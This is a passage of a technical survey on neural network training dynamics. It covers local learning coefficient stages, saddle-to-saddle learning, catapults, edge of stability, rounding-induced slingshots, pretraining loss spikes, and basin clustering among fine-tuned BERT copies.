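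Any error in the loss at w* also matters, because the estimate multiplies it by nβ. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) studies this problem in toy models where the lowest loss in the basin is unknown and each measurement of the loss is noisy. At nβ = 21.7, a checkpoint whose loss is 0.05 above the lowest in its basin gives an estimate about 1.1 too low.

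Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training when the pull was strong enough, but they regard the reason as an open problem. *From Global to Local* (2025) likewise notes that this kind of local sampling does well in tests but has no theoretical guarantee. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compared SGLD with a slower standard sampling method on a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the estimates agreed. However, that test was run at the true solution, so it is weak evidence about checkpoints from the middle of training.

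Hoogland and colleagues speculate that the walk measures the LLC of a different loss, one whose gradient is already zero at the current weights. A theorem in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) could support a version of this. If a network's gradients are nearly the same on the real data and on some simpler data, random walks on the two losses stay close together. A model that has learned only common word pairs might then be near a minimum for text made up only of such pairs, and the estimate would describe the loss on that simpler text.

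### Five stages in a small language model

The language model has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of ordinary text. They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout the run with 20 random walks of 200 steps each. They then fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and placed a boundary wherever its slope was zero or nearly zero. The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for "nearly zero", but once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further judgment.

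| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions came to follow the frequencies of word pairs |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | The model began to use the positions of tokens and learned common longer sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
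| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No major change found |

The researchers used separate tests to match the stages to the model's behaviour and structure. To find when the model began to use positions, for example, they set the weights that encode position to zero and measured how much the loss rose. The loss barely rose until the end of LM1, and after that it rose more and more.

During LM2, the heads that would later form the induction mechanism began to write to and read from the same directions, before their attention patterns or the model's output measurably changed. So a stage's mechanism can start to form before the stage begins.

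The fall in LM3 is small, corresponding at nβ = 21.7 to a difference of only 0.07 in the average loss along the walks. The loss was also falling during this stage, so the checkpoints were not minima. The researchers found stages LM1 to LM4 in all five seeds, which makes random error unlikely, but a systematic bias would also recur in every seed. They also saw a fall in a one-layer model between steps 400 and 900, just before a bump in its loss. One-layer models of this kind don't form induction heads, so the fall is not specific to the formation of induction heads.

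### Five stages in a regression model

The other transformer learned in-context linear regression. Each sequence has its own hidden list of four numbers, t, and contains up to eight examples of an input x and an output y, where y is t·x plus noise. To predict y for a new x, the network has to work out t from the earlier examples. The network has two layers with four heads each, MLP layers and 51,717 weights, and the researchers trained it for 500,000 steps.

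| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The network learned to predict about 0, the best guess without the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in the last normalization layer went to zero |
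| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same collapse spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No major change found |

LR4 is the more convincing case of a falling LLC. The loss fell by only about 0.08 from the start of LR4 to the end of training, so the checkpoints were probably not far above the bottom of their basin. With nβ = 66.7, as used here, an error of 0.08 in the loss would change the estimate by about 5, far less than 44.

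Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the LLC fell because some normalization weights collapsed toward zero. A normalization layer multiplies each of its 64 signals by a learned weight. If that weight is zero, the later weights that read the signal no longer affect the output. Each weight that drops out of use completely lowers the LLC by about 1/2, so a fall of 44 would correspond to about 88 weights. The collapse happened without weight decay or dropout. But the argument requires weights that are exactly zero, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that the collapse caused the fall.

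All five seeds went through the same five stages. For comparison, the researchers tracked the total curvature of the loss and its largest curvature in any direction. These measures revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages. The curvature began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and began to rise again at about step 120,000, while the LLC was falling.

### Smaller parts and larger models

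A single number for a whole network can reveal only large changes. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) measures the LLC of separate parts of the same kind of language model, and also measures it on chosen data. In one version, the data come from the predictions of a one-layer transformer, so the estimate depends on how the model relates to that simpler model.

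*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies the same five stages using susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to small changes in the data. It still lists the main changes in LM5, which covers two thirds of the run, as undetermined. Neither paper identified any new mechanism that formed in that stage.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning, replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the reward a system gets and the most it could get. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies it to models hundreds of times larger than Hoogland and colleagues' language model.

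Estimates from different papers are hard to compare because they use different values of the pull γ. It is 100 for Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model and 13.3 for their regression model, but only 0.01 in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), a later study of regression models. Estimates for part of a network are also hard to compare with estimates for the whole. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an LLC of about 117 for a small network that had grokked and about 147 for one block of it, though one would expect the block's LLC to be lower because it has fewer directions. For a single inactive neuron, the estimate was negative at every setting. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that any local coefficient requires a choice of scale, and in practice γ sets that scale.

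### Training from saddle to saddle

An older account explains stages without the LLC. When training starts from very small weights, gradient descent can pass close to a series of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. It slows down near each one, then leaves along a downhill direction and gains a new component of the solution. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), the loss then alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops.

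A linear network with two components shows how this works. Each component has its own input and output and its own pair of weights, and the network should multiply one input by 3 and the other by 1. Its loss is

L = (a₁b₁ − 3)² + (a₂b₂ − 1)²

All four weights start at 0.001 and follow gradient flow. While the weights are small, those of the strong component grow at a rate of about 6 and those of the weak component at a rate of about 2, because each component's rate is proportional to its target.

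| Time | a₁b₁ (target 3) | a₂b₂ (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.015 | 0.00002 | 9.91 |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 0.0001 | 3.06 |
| 1.7 | 2.99 | 0.0009 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 3.5 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 4.2 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.002 |

The run starts next to a saddle where all four weights are zero. At time 1.7 it is close to a second saddle, where a₁b₁ = 3 and a₂ = b₂ = 0. There the loss falls if a₂ and b₂ grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. The run stays near this saddle for a while because a₂ and b₂ are still tiny. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so the network does not cross a barrier when it abruptly gains a new component.

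Researchers have proved that training works this way for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data. Proving this for the whole course of training in deeper networks remains an open problem, according to *Neuron Pursuit*. *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2024) supports part of this picture. It proves that a network can stay near a critical point for much longer than the earlier stages last, and argues less rigorously that the network then gradually leaves.

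The stages in which Hoogland and colleagues see the LLC rise fit the saddle account fairly well, since a network that gains components usually uses more weights. The stages in which it falls do not fit, because in this account the network only gets more complex. Singular learning theory also gives no reason for a run to visit the less degenerate region first, because the later region has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, and so a lower free energy for any amount of data. Hoogland and colleagues consider these stages unexplained.

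### What a new stage implies about the basin

In the two-component network, a run that leaves the saddle at a₂ = b₂ = 0 can end at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for the weak component, two solutions separated by the barrier of 1. The sign of a₂ + b₂ determines which, so a sibling ends at the other solution if a disturbance is large enough to change that sign. The sum is 0.002 at the start, 0.06 at time 1.7 and 0.29 at time 2.5. For the strong component, the sum a₁ + b₁ is already 0.24 at time 0.8, when a₂ + b₂ is only 0.01. A disturbance of 0.1 at that time could therefore send siblings to opposite solutions for the weak component but not for the strong one.

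So a network can settle on one component long before another, and sibling runs can diverge at each escape from a saddle. The endpoint reading would then be false for any checkpoint before the last escape at which they can diverge. The trapping reading could still hold if "region" means a connected low-loss region. Both final solutions lie in the region the run already occupied if the loss threshold is at least 1, but in separate regions if it is lower.

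Siblings may separate less easily in practice than the example suggests. The gradient for a₂ is proportional to b₂, so minibatch noise is also tiny near the saddle and would rarely change the sign. In a wider nonlinear network, a neuron with small weights also has a direction, and noise proportional to the weights could still change that direction before the neuron grows. Nobody seems to have tested at a known saddle whether this happens often enough to separate siblings.

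We cannot use the LLC to determine whether two siblings end up on the same side of a barrier. The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same LLC, so siblings could go through identical stages and still end up on opposite sides. The LLC can also stay the same from one stage to the next. If we measure it at each saddle on a task that includes only the components learned so far, the LLC of the two-component network is 1 at both saddles and 1 at the end. It can also change within one connected region, as it does on the loss a²b⁴. The collapse in LR3 and LR4 may be an example of this, because a weight that no longer affects the output can move freely without changing the loss.

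Testing whether these stages involve a choice between basins would require running the sibling experiment from each stage boundary and measuring the barrier on ordinary data, as well as on repeated sequences for LM4 and large inputs for LR3. It would also help to find the downhill directions at each plateau and check whether the siblings leave along the same one. For the language model, one training run took about 6 GPU hours, so training two siblings from each of the four boundaries would take less than 48, whereas estimating the LLC across the checkpoints of a single run took about 200.

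## Loss spikes, catapults and slingshots

The training loss sometimes shoots up and then comes back down, occasionally late in a run. If the loss climbs high enough, the network could end up in a different valley, so these instabilities are the most obvious way for a network to leave the region it had settled in. If they often moved networks to a different valley, the trapping reading would be false.

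### The catapult

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explain one such instability with a network simple enough to solve. Its smallest version has two weights, u and v, and outputs f = uv when the correct output is 0. The loss is f²/2, so the gradient is f·v for u and f·u for v. With learning rate h, one step of gradient descent gives

u' = u − h f v and v' = v − h f u

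Multiplying these two, and adding their squares, gives exact equations for the output f and for k = u² + v²:

f' = f (1 − hk + h²f²)

k' = k + h f² (hk − 4)

k is the curvature of the loss across the valley at its bottom, where f = 0. While f is small, each step multiplies f by about 1 − hk. If hk is below 2, f shrinks and the run settles. If hk is between 2 and 4, f changes sign at every step and grows, so the run jumps from one side of the valley to the other and lands higher each time. But hk − 4 is then negative, so k falls, and falls faster as f grows. Once hk is below 2, the steps are stable again. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. If hk starts above 4, k grows as well and the loss diverges.

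The table follows a run with h = 1 that starts at f = 0.1 and k = 2.5.

| Step | Output f | Curvature k | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 2.50 | 0.005 |
| 1 | −0.149 | 2.49 | 0.011 |
| 3 | −0.306 | 2.38 | 0.047 |
| 5 | −0.421 | 1.95 | 0.089 |
| 6 | 0.326 | 1.59 | 0.053 |
| 8 | 0.048 | 1.27 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 1.26 | 0.000005 |

The loss rises to almost 18 times its starting value, and the run ends with half its starting curvature. If u is the larger weight and v the smaller, the run goes from about (u, v) = (1.58, 0.06) to (1.12, 0). Both points lie on or beside the axis v = 0, where the loss is zero everywhere, so the barrier between them is zero. A loss spike during a run is therefore not evidence of a barrier between the points where the run starts and ends.

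A stronger catapult can move the run to the other axis. From k = 3.5, with f again at 0.1, the loss peaks at 0.81 and the run ends near (0, 0.59). The straight line from the minimum nearest the start to the endpoint now has a barrier of 0.037, but the two axes cross at the origin, so a path of zero loss still connects the two points.

If the correct output is 0.1 instead of 0, the good solutions form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Every path between them passes through a point where uv = 0 and the loss is 0.005. Two copies start at u = 1.87, one with uv = 0.09 and the other with uv = 0.11, so each has a loss of 0.00005. Again with h = 1, the loss of both copies rises to about 1 within six steps. After this catapult, the first copy settles where both weights are positive and the second where both are negative, so a difference of 0.01 in the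 starting value of v determines which basin each copy reaches.

So catapults can in principle separate siblings. In a network with n neurons in its hidden layer, f² in these equations becomes f²/n, so f has to grow to about √n before the curvature falls noticeably. This takes a number of steps proportional to log n, and Lewkowycz and colleagues expect it to happen within about the first 100 steps in practical networks. ResNet-20's basin isn't determined until around step 2,000, so a catapult at the start of training helps determine the basin and cannot move the network out of one that was already determined.

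Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three regimes in deep networks trained with a squared-error loss, but the upper limit for networks with ReLU neurons, a common type, was about hk = 12 instead of 4. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 reached its best test accuracy at learning rates in the catapult range.

### Training at the edge of stability

A catapult can happen later only if hk rises above 2 again. This is common in full-batch gradient descent, because the curvature tends to increase during training until it reaches about 2/h. The curvature then hovers there, while the loss moves up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues named this the edge of stability in 2021.

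Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes a two-variable model of why the curvature stays there. Let q be the displacement across the steepest direction of the valley and k the curvature in that direction:

q' = (1 − hk) q

k' = k + h (α − c q²)

The constant α is the rate at which training sharpens the valley, and c describes how strongly the oscillation flattens it. When k is above 2/h, q grows until c q² exceeds α, and then k falls. When k is below 2/h, q shrinks until c q² is less than α, and then k rises again. *Gradient Descent with Polyak's Momentum Finds Flatter Minima via Large Catapults* (2023) describes the edge of stability as a repeating cycle of sharpening and catapult, and finds larger catapults when momentum is used with a learning rate that rises gradually at the start.

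These repeated catapults are much weaker than the ones that changed basins in the example above. Farid trained a one-block transformer with full-batch gradient descent at 56 learning rates between 0.02 and 4, with three seeds. In the 144 runs that did not diverge, the final value of hk had a median of 2.14 and never exceeded 2.42.

We can compare this with crossing a ridge in a simple landscape. Farid uses the loss (q² − 1)²/4, which has valleys at −1 and +1, each with curvature k = 2 at the bottom. With step size h = 1.2, hk is 2.4 at the bottom, and a run can bounce forever between 0.73 and 1.14, on opposite sides of the same valley. A step crosses to the other valley only if it starts where q² is greater than 1 + 1/h. A run that starts between the two sides of its valley can reach such a point only if h is above about 1.6, which puts hk above about 3.2 at the bottom. In this landscape,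 a run hovering near the edge of stability, where hk is about 2, would stay in its own valley.

Real networks have many steep directions, and the ridges between their valleys may be lower. In Farid's transformer, two to six directions had curvature above 2/h at once, and the steepest directions changed at almost every step. Neither the two-variable model nor the one-weight landscape covers this case. These measurements at least show no sign of the large swings that separated the two copies earlier.

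### Slingshots

Slingshots come much later than the first catapult. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo a prime, using Adam without weight decay. The network fitted its training data by about step 300. After that, the norm of its last layer's weights alternated between rapid growth and plateaus. Each time growth changed to a plateau, the training loss spiked and the network briefly got some training examples wrong again. The features (the inputs to the last layer) hardly changed while the norm grew but changed quickly at these transitions.

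Test accuracy began to improve only after about 100,000 steps, usually right after a slingshot began. Thilak and colleagues report that without explicit regularization, grokking happened almost only at the start of slingshots. They suggest that the weight norm grows until the loss is steeply curved, which abruptly moves the weights to a different region of weight space. If so, grokking would be a jump between basins that is visible in the loss.

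They saw slingshots with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which all divide each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients. They did not see them with plain SGD or SGD with momentum. The models included transformers, ordinary fully connected networks and even linear networks, on images as well as arithmetic. Slingshots also depended on ε, a small constant in Adam's update:

change in weight = −h · m / (√s + ε)

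Here m and s are Adam's running averages of the gradient and of its square. With a larger ε, there were fewer slingshots and the networks grokked later. With the largest value, 0.00001, the network had no slingshots and still had not generalized after 500,000 steps.

Slingshots and grokking do not always occur together. Some of Thilak and colleagues' runs had slingshots but did not grok, and Tian and colleagues saw the same under their symmetric data split. With weight decay, Thilak and colleagues' network generalized about as well as without it and much sooner, and training was stable with no clear slingshot.

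### The role of rounding

Later work traces slingshots to rounding errors. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores to probabilities. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example with three classes whose logits are 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. The gradient for each wrong class is about 0.000000015, and the three gradients should add up to zero. Standard software computes the correct class's gradient from its probability, which is 0.99999997. In the usual 32-bit number format, this rounds to exactly 1, so the gradient becomes 0. The wrong classes' gradients do not round to zero, because the format can store very small numbers accurately when they aren't added to 1.

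*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains how gradients that no longer add up to zero lead to a loss spike. Every update pushes the average of the last layer's weights slightly in the direction opposite to the average feature. This pushes the average feature the other way, and the two reinforce each other until both grow exponentially. Eventually the correct answer's lead over the others shrinks for a few training examples, and those examples' gradients reappear. By then Adam's s is tiny, because it has averaged almost only near-zero gradients. Dividing by its square root makes the step typically about 50 times larger than in the previous epoch, and the loss jumps to the level of random guessing.

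Computing only the loss in 64-bit numbers removed the spikes, even though the weights stayed in 32-bit format. Barron and colleagues removed them without extra precision by rewriting the formula so that it never adds the small number to 1. These are strong tests of whether the loss landscape causes the slingshots, which disappeared even though neither change alters the loss function in exact arithmetic.

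The corrected formula also makes it possible to see what a slingshot does to generalization. Barron and colleagues compared the two formulas on several arithmetic tasks:

| Task | Weight decay | Standard formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b modulo 31 | Yes | 94% test accuracy, with repeated spikes | 100%, and sooner in all five seeds |
| a² + b² modulo 97 | No | 61%, then 23% after a spike | 85%, with no spike |

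On a² + b², the two versions had about the same accuracy until the first spike, around step 1,250, which then wiped out most of the network's test accuracy. On modular division, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that each spike came with a stepwise gain in test accuracy.

Barron and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on what else limits the size of the weights during training. If a network normalizes its signals just before the last layer and uses no weight decay, each spike makes the weights larger, so later steps are smaller relative to them, and the slingshot works like an accidental cut in the learning rate. If weight decay already limits the weights, the spikes only do harm.

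These results weaken the idea that grokking needs a jump, because networks generalize without slingshots when the software rounds correctly. But a slingshot, when one occurs, could still move the network to another basin. Even if a rounding error starts the spike, the step that follows is a large one in the real loss landscape.

### Loss spikes in language-model pretraining

Large language models also have loss spikes, and developers treat them mainly as an engineering problem. *COPUS* (2026), a study of batch sizes, reports that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, had roughly 20 spikes during pretraining. Its developers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. The developers of OPT, another large model, lowered the learning rate before they restarted.

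Recent projects distinguish narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little damage, from wide ones. According to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on training a model with 300 billion weights, a wide spike can lower scores on standard tests almost to the level of random guessing. The model's developers skip the update when they detect a spike, return the data to a later batch at random, and reduce the learning rate if the spike continues. The developers of *K2-V2* (2025), an open language model, rolled training back only for wide spikes.

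Spikes can also occur later in training. In K2-V2, the great majority came in the first 40% of the run. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that only 52% came that early in a comparable model from the successor family, which has 32 billion weights. It also reports that the size of the gradient is of little use for predicting a spike.

Loss spikes seem to have several causes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found a pattern like the slingshot's in a small transformer with about 10 million weights. Before each of seven spikes, Adam's running average s shrank by 0.1% per step in some layers, which is how fast it shrinks when new gradients add almost nothing to it. The steps therefore kept getting larger until training became unstable. Giving old gradients less weight in the average reduced the spikes. *COPUS* describes a related problem when the batch size increases during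 training. The learning rate goes up at once, but s still reflects the old gradients, so the steps are too large for a few updates.

The data also contribute to loss spikes but are not the whole cause. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) provoked spikes in models with 28 million to 1.4 billion weights by raising the learning rate. Skipping the batch that triggered a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only delayed the next spike. The PaLM developers had found that the same batches did not cause a spike when replayed from a different checkpoint. The weights and optimizer state must therefore already be fragile when the spike comes.

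Chen and colleagues also studied a slower failure, which they call a time-bomb spike. The model trains normally for a long time, and then its loss starts to rise and never recovers. They propose that rounding is again the cause, though in a different place. Adam lets the average of all the logits drift upwards, which should be harmless, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But language models usually compute logits in a 16-bit format, which can store numbers between 64 and 128 only in steps of 0.5. If two logits are 1.3 and 0.7, the first is 1.8 times as probable as the second. After adding 100 to both, they round to 101.5 and 100.5, and the first is 2.7 times as probable.

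Among their smallest models, those with the least precise arithmetic failed first, while those that computed the last layer in 32-bit numbers stayed stable in all five seeds. Barron and colleagues' corrected formula delayed these failures in the least precise setting but did not prevent them, so slingshots and time bombs are different faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that spikes caused by high learning rates in small models may differ from spikes in large ones.

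Whether spikes move finished models into new basins depends as much on how developers handle the spikes as on what causes them. If developers roll back every wide spike, the finished model's training history contains only narrow spikes, from which it recovered within a few steps. A time bomb that never recovers leaves no second solution to compare with the first. So even if wide spikes do move models into new basins, many finished language models would not have been affected.

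### Testing whether a spike changes the basin

The slingshot experiments measured how far the weights moved and how the features and test accuracy changed. Each of these changes can happen within a single basin.

Thilak and colleagues compared the direction of the weights before the last layer with their direction at initialization. The difference was larger in checkpoints taken after a slingshot, but those checkpoints come later in training, when the weights have had more time to move. The distance between two sets of weights is also weak evidence of a loss barrier between them.

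The sudden change in features is better evidence that the network's mechanism changed. But a mechanism can change without any barrier, as in the example of the table and the rule. A fall in test accuracy from 61% to 23% is also large, but if the training loss is still high at that moment, the network is not at a solution, and what matters is where it settles afterwards.

A run that recovers quickly from a loss spike has not necessarily returned to its old basin, because finding a new one doesn't always take longer. In the two-weight example, the copy that changed basins recovered as quickly as the one that did not.

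The strongest hint that a run crosses into another valley is the downward curvature that Notsawo and colleagues found during slingshots. But a run that climbs the side of a valley and comes back down can also pass through regions of downward curvature. Farid lists as an open problem whether loss spikes in large pretraining runs are catapults, crossings of the stability limit or escapes from a basin.

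A fairly simple direct test for a narrow spike would be to measure the loss barrier between a checkpoint from just before the spike and one from after the loss has recovered. The weights also move during ordinary training, so a high barrier alone would not show that the spike was responsible. An experimenter would also need to measure the barrier over an equally long stretch without a spike, for comparison.

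Sibling runs would show more clearly whether a spike changes the basin. Barron and colleagues' two formulas suit this test because they differ only in rounding. One could copy a network shortly before its first slingshot, continue one copy with the standard formula and the other with the corrected one, and train both until their training loss is low again. If the barrier in training loss between them is high, while two copies that both use the corrected formula have no barrier between them, the spike changed the basin.

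Language-model developers already produce something close to such pairs. When they roll back, the abandoned branch and its replacement start from the same checkpoint, but only the abandoned branch contains the spike. Abandoned branches usually end soon after the spike, so someone would have to continue them until they recover. This would be feasible for a model with a few hundred million weights, and it would show whether a wide spike sends the model to a different solution or only delays its arrival at the same one.

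## Fine-tuned language models that reach different solutions from one start

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained network on a narrower task. Fine-tuning the same network several times with different random seeds is a sibling experiment, because all the copies start from the same pretrained weights. If pretraining determines the solution, the copies should end up linearly connected.

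Copies of a pretrained image model generally stay in one basin during fine-tuning. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues found this for a vision model in 2020, and the copies also ended up close together, with similar internal features. Networks they trained from scratch had barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights. Many researchers assumed the result held for pretrained networks in general, until Juneja and colleagues found counterexamples in text classification.

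### Two clusters from one BERT

Juneja and colleagues studied copies of BERT fine-tuned on three tasks. The model decides whether one sentence follows from another in MNLI, whether two questions from Quora ask the same thing in QQP, and whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA. Each copy had a new output layer, the classifier head. The 100 MNLI copies differed only in the seed that sets the head's initial weights and the order of the examples, and so did the 100 QQP copies. The 48 CoLA copies seem to have differed only in the order of the examples.

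Copies of one model usually score about the same on ordinary test data, so Juneja and colleagues also used diagnostic sets, which contain examples on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. For MNLI they used HANS, which has three kinds of trap:

- *Lexical overlap.* "The pilot called the nurse" uses the same words as "The nurse called the pilot" but does not follow from it.
- *Subsequence.* "The pilot slept" is a continuous piece of "The nurse near the pilot slept".
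- *Constituent.* "The nurse slept" is a complete clause of "If the nurse slept, the pilot sang".

PAWS, the diagnostic set for QQP, contains questions with their words rearranged, which can change the meaning. The diagnostic sentences for CoLA come from different linguistics papers than the training sentences.

They then computed the convexity gap for every pair of models, which is the largest barrier on any piece of the line between the two. They measured the loss at 11 points on each line, using 512 held-out examples, and grouped models with small gaps between them. On MNLI and QQP, two clusters appeared. On CoLA, one model accounted for all the large gaps. In the table, the QQP scores balance missed duplicates against false alarms, and the CoLA scores are correlations between the model's answers and the correct ones.

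| Task | Ordinary test, larger cluster | Ordinary test, smaller cluster | Diagnostic test, larger cluster | Diagnostic test, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The clearest split is on MNLI. The diagnostic test uses lexical-overlap traps, in which the two sentences share words but the second never follows from the first, so a model that answers yes whenever the words match scores zero. The larger cluster did much better than the smaller one, which has 12 models, but it still got 70% of the traps wrong. Juneja and colleagues call the models in the larger cluster "generalizing", which is accurate only in comparison with the smaller cluster.

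On QQP, the clusters hardly differ on PAWS, and the ordinary test score predicted the convexity gaps better than PAWS did. Juneja and colleagues accept that PAWS may not capture what separates these clusters. On CoLA, the single outlier did better on the diagnostic sentences than the other 47 models, so a separate basin is not necessarily a worse one.

### What the MNLI clusters have in common

Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller MNLI cluster as treating a sentence as an unordered set of words, and the larger one as using heuristics that depend on syntax. Their evidence includes the constituent traps, where the ranking reverses and models in the smaller cluster tend to do better. Only a model that recognizes a clause as a unit can be misled by these traps.

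This explanation must be incomplete, however. The words of a clause all appear in the longer sentence, so a model that only checked for matching words would also fail on the constituent traps. Perhaps the models in the smaller cluster also respond to particular words, such as "if", without working out the structure of the sentence. The difference between the clusters is probably not just sensitivity to word order either, because cluster membership predicted the subsequence scores poorly.

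Another possible explanation is that the weaker models simply reached sharper minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. To test this, Juneja and colleagues let each weight w change by at most 0.00001 × (|w| + 1), searched for the highest loss within these limits, and computed

sharpness = 100 × (highest loss − original loss) / (1 + original loss)

Sharpness predicted the HANS scores poorly, while cluster membership predicted them much better. Sharpness is also hard to interpret, because networks that compute the same function can have different curvature. In the toy network with the loss (ab − 1)², for example, the weights (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) give the same function but different curvature.

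Symmetry does not explain the clusters either. Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering of the neurons that would bring the models closer together, and the best one they found left every neuron in place. They may have missed a better reordering, and they did not try the other symmetries of transformers. However, a symmetry leaves a network's answers unchanged, so it could explain part of a barrier but not the different scores on HANS.

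A more serious alternative explanation is that the barriers just reflect how far apart two models' weights are. This is possible in principle, since grouping the models by the plain distance between their weights gave clusters almost as clear. The evidence against this is that the same increase in the convexity gap generally came with a larger increase in distance for two models in the same cluster than for two models in different clusters, though there was no sharp division between the two kinds of pair.

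The clusters are separate linear basins, but curved low-loss paths can connect them. Juneja and colleagues found such paths from a weaker MNLI model to a stronger one. The ordinary MNLI loss stayed nearly constant along these paths, while the loss on the lexical-overlap traps rose to a peak between the two models. On the straight line between two weaker models, the loss on these traps fell well below its value at either end. The weaker basin therefore contains solutions with lower loss on the traps than the ones training found, although the lower loss did not always come with higher accuracy.

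### Evidence for and against early commitment

The 100 MNLI copies ended in more than one basin, so training after pretraining does not always refine a solution already chosen. But fine-tuning replaces the loss function and adds an output layer, so a network's solution can be settled for its pretraining text and still be undetermined for a new task. Juneja and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model may favour a small set of basins instead of a single one. Pretraining also made one outcome much more common, with 88 of the 100 MNLI copies and 47 of the 48 CoLA copies ending in the larger cluster.

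Within fine-tuning, however, the final behaviour of some models could be predicted before training ended. Juneja and colleagues computed the clusters for the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning. Models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre as training went on, so more training would not have corrected a poor strategy in these models. Some of the weaker models near the boundary drifted towards the better cluster. Juneja and colleagues say that the basins trap a portion of the runs.

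This is trapping in a weaker sense than the trapping reading requires, because the clusters come from comparing models with one another at the same stage, not with their own earlier weights. Three snapshots also give only a rough idea of when a run settles, and the models that drifted had not settled by the earlier snapshots.

Kwok and colleagues tested the timing more directly by making their single controlled disturbance during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with published checkpoints, on five language tasks. Disturbances earlier in fine-tuning led to larger barriers, whichever pretraining checkpoint they started from. This matches the pattern in image classifiers trained from scratch, except that time is counted from the start of fine-tuning.

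The new classifier head may explain part of this early sensitivity. Suppose a network multiplies a pretrained weight f = 0.1 by a new head weight v, and the loss is (vf − 1)². If v starts at 0.3, gradient flow takes the network to about v = 1.02 and f = 0.98. If v starts at −0.3, the network goes to about v = −1.02 and f = −0.98, so the random head has reversed the sign of the pretrained weight. The loss rises from 0 to 1 along the straight line between these two solutions. But if training first updates only v, with f fixed at 0.1, v goes to 10 from either start, and both runs begin full fine-tuning from the same point.

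Juneja and colleagues tried this procedure on BERT, training the head alone before the rest of the network. The convexity gaps on MNLI became much smaller and the strong clusters disappeared, leaving one slight outlier. In ordinary fine-tuning, much of the choice between basins seems to depend on the random head, which shifts the pretrained weights in the first steps. The head cannot be the only cause, because the order of the examples alone apparently produced the CoLA outlier.

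### Whether more pretraining settles the basin

If pretraining gradually settles which solution fine-tuning will reach, copies that start from later checkpoints should be better connected. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* found evidence for this by pretraining RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture, from scratch and fine-tuning pairs of copies on MNLI from successive checkpoints. From 6,250 pretraining steps onwards, performance did not drop on the line between the copies. At 2,048 sequences per step, 6,250 steps took about 5% of the computation used to pretrain BERT.

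They also fine-tuned the language model T5 on MNLI and on ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task. Copies with different data orders or different initial noise in their weights were linearly connected after 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 steps. Two copies trained on separate halves of MNLI were also linearly connected, so the connection did not depend on memorizing the same examples.

Adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into an otherwise frozen network, gave a different result. In T5 they had about 2.4% as many trainable weights as full fine-tuning. Adapters trained from different random starting weights showed a marked drop in performance on the straight line between them, although a curved path without a significant drop joined them. This is further evidence that the randomly initialized parts of a network strongly influence which basin it reaches.

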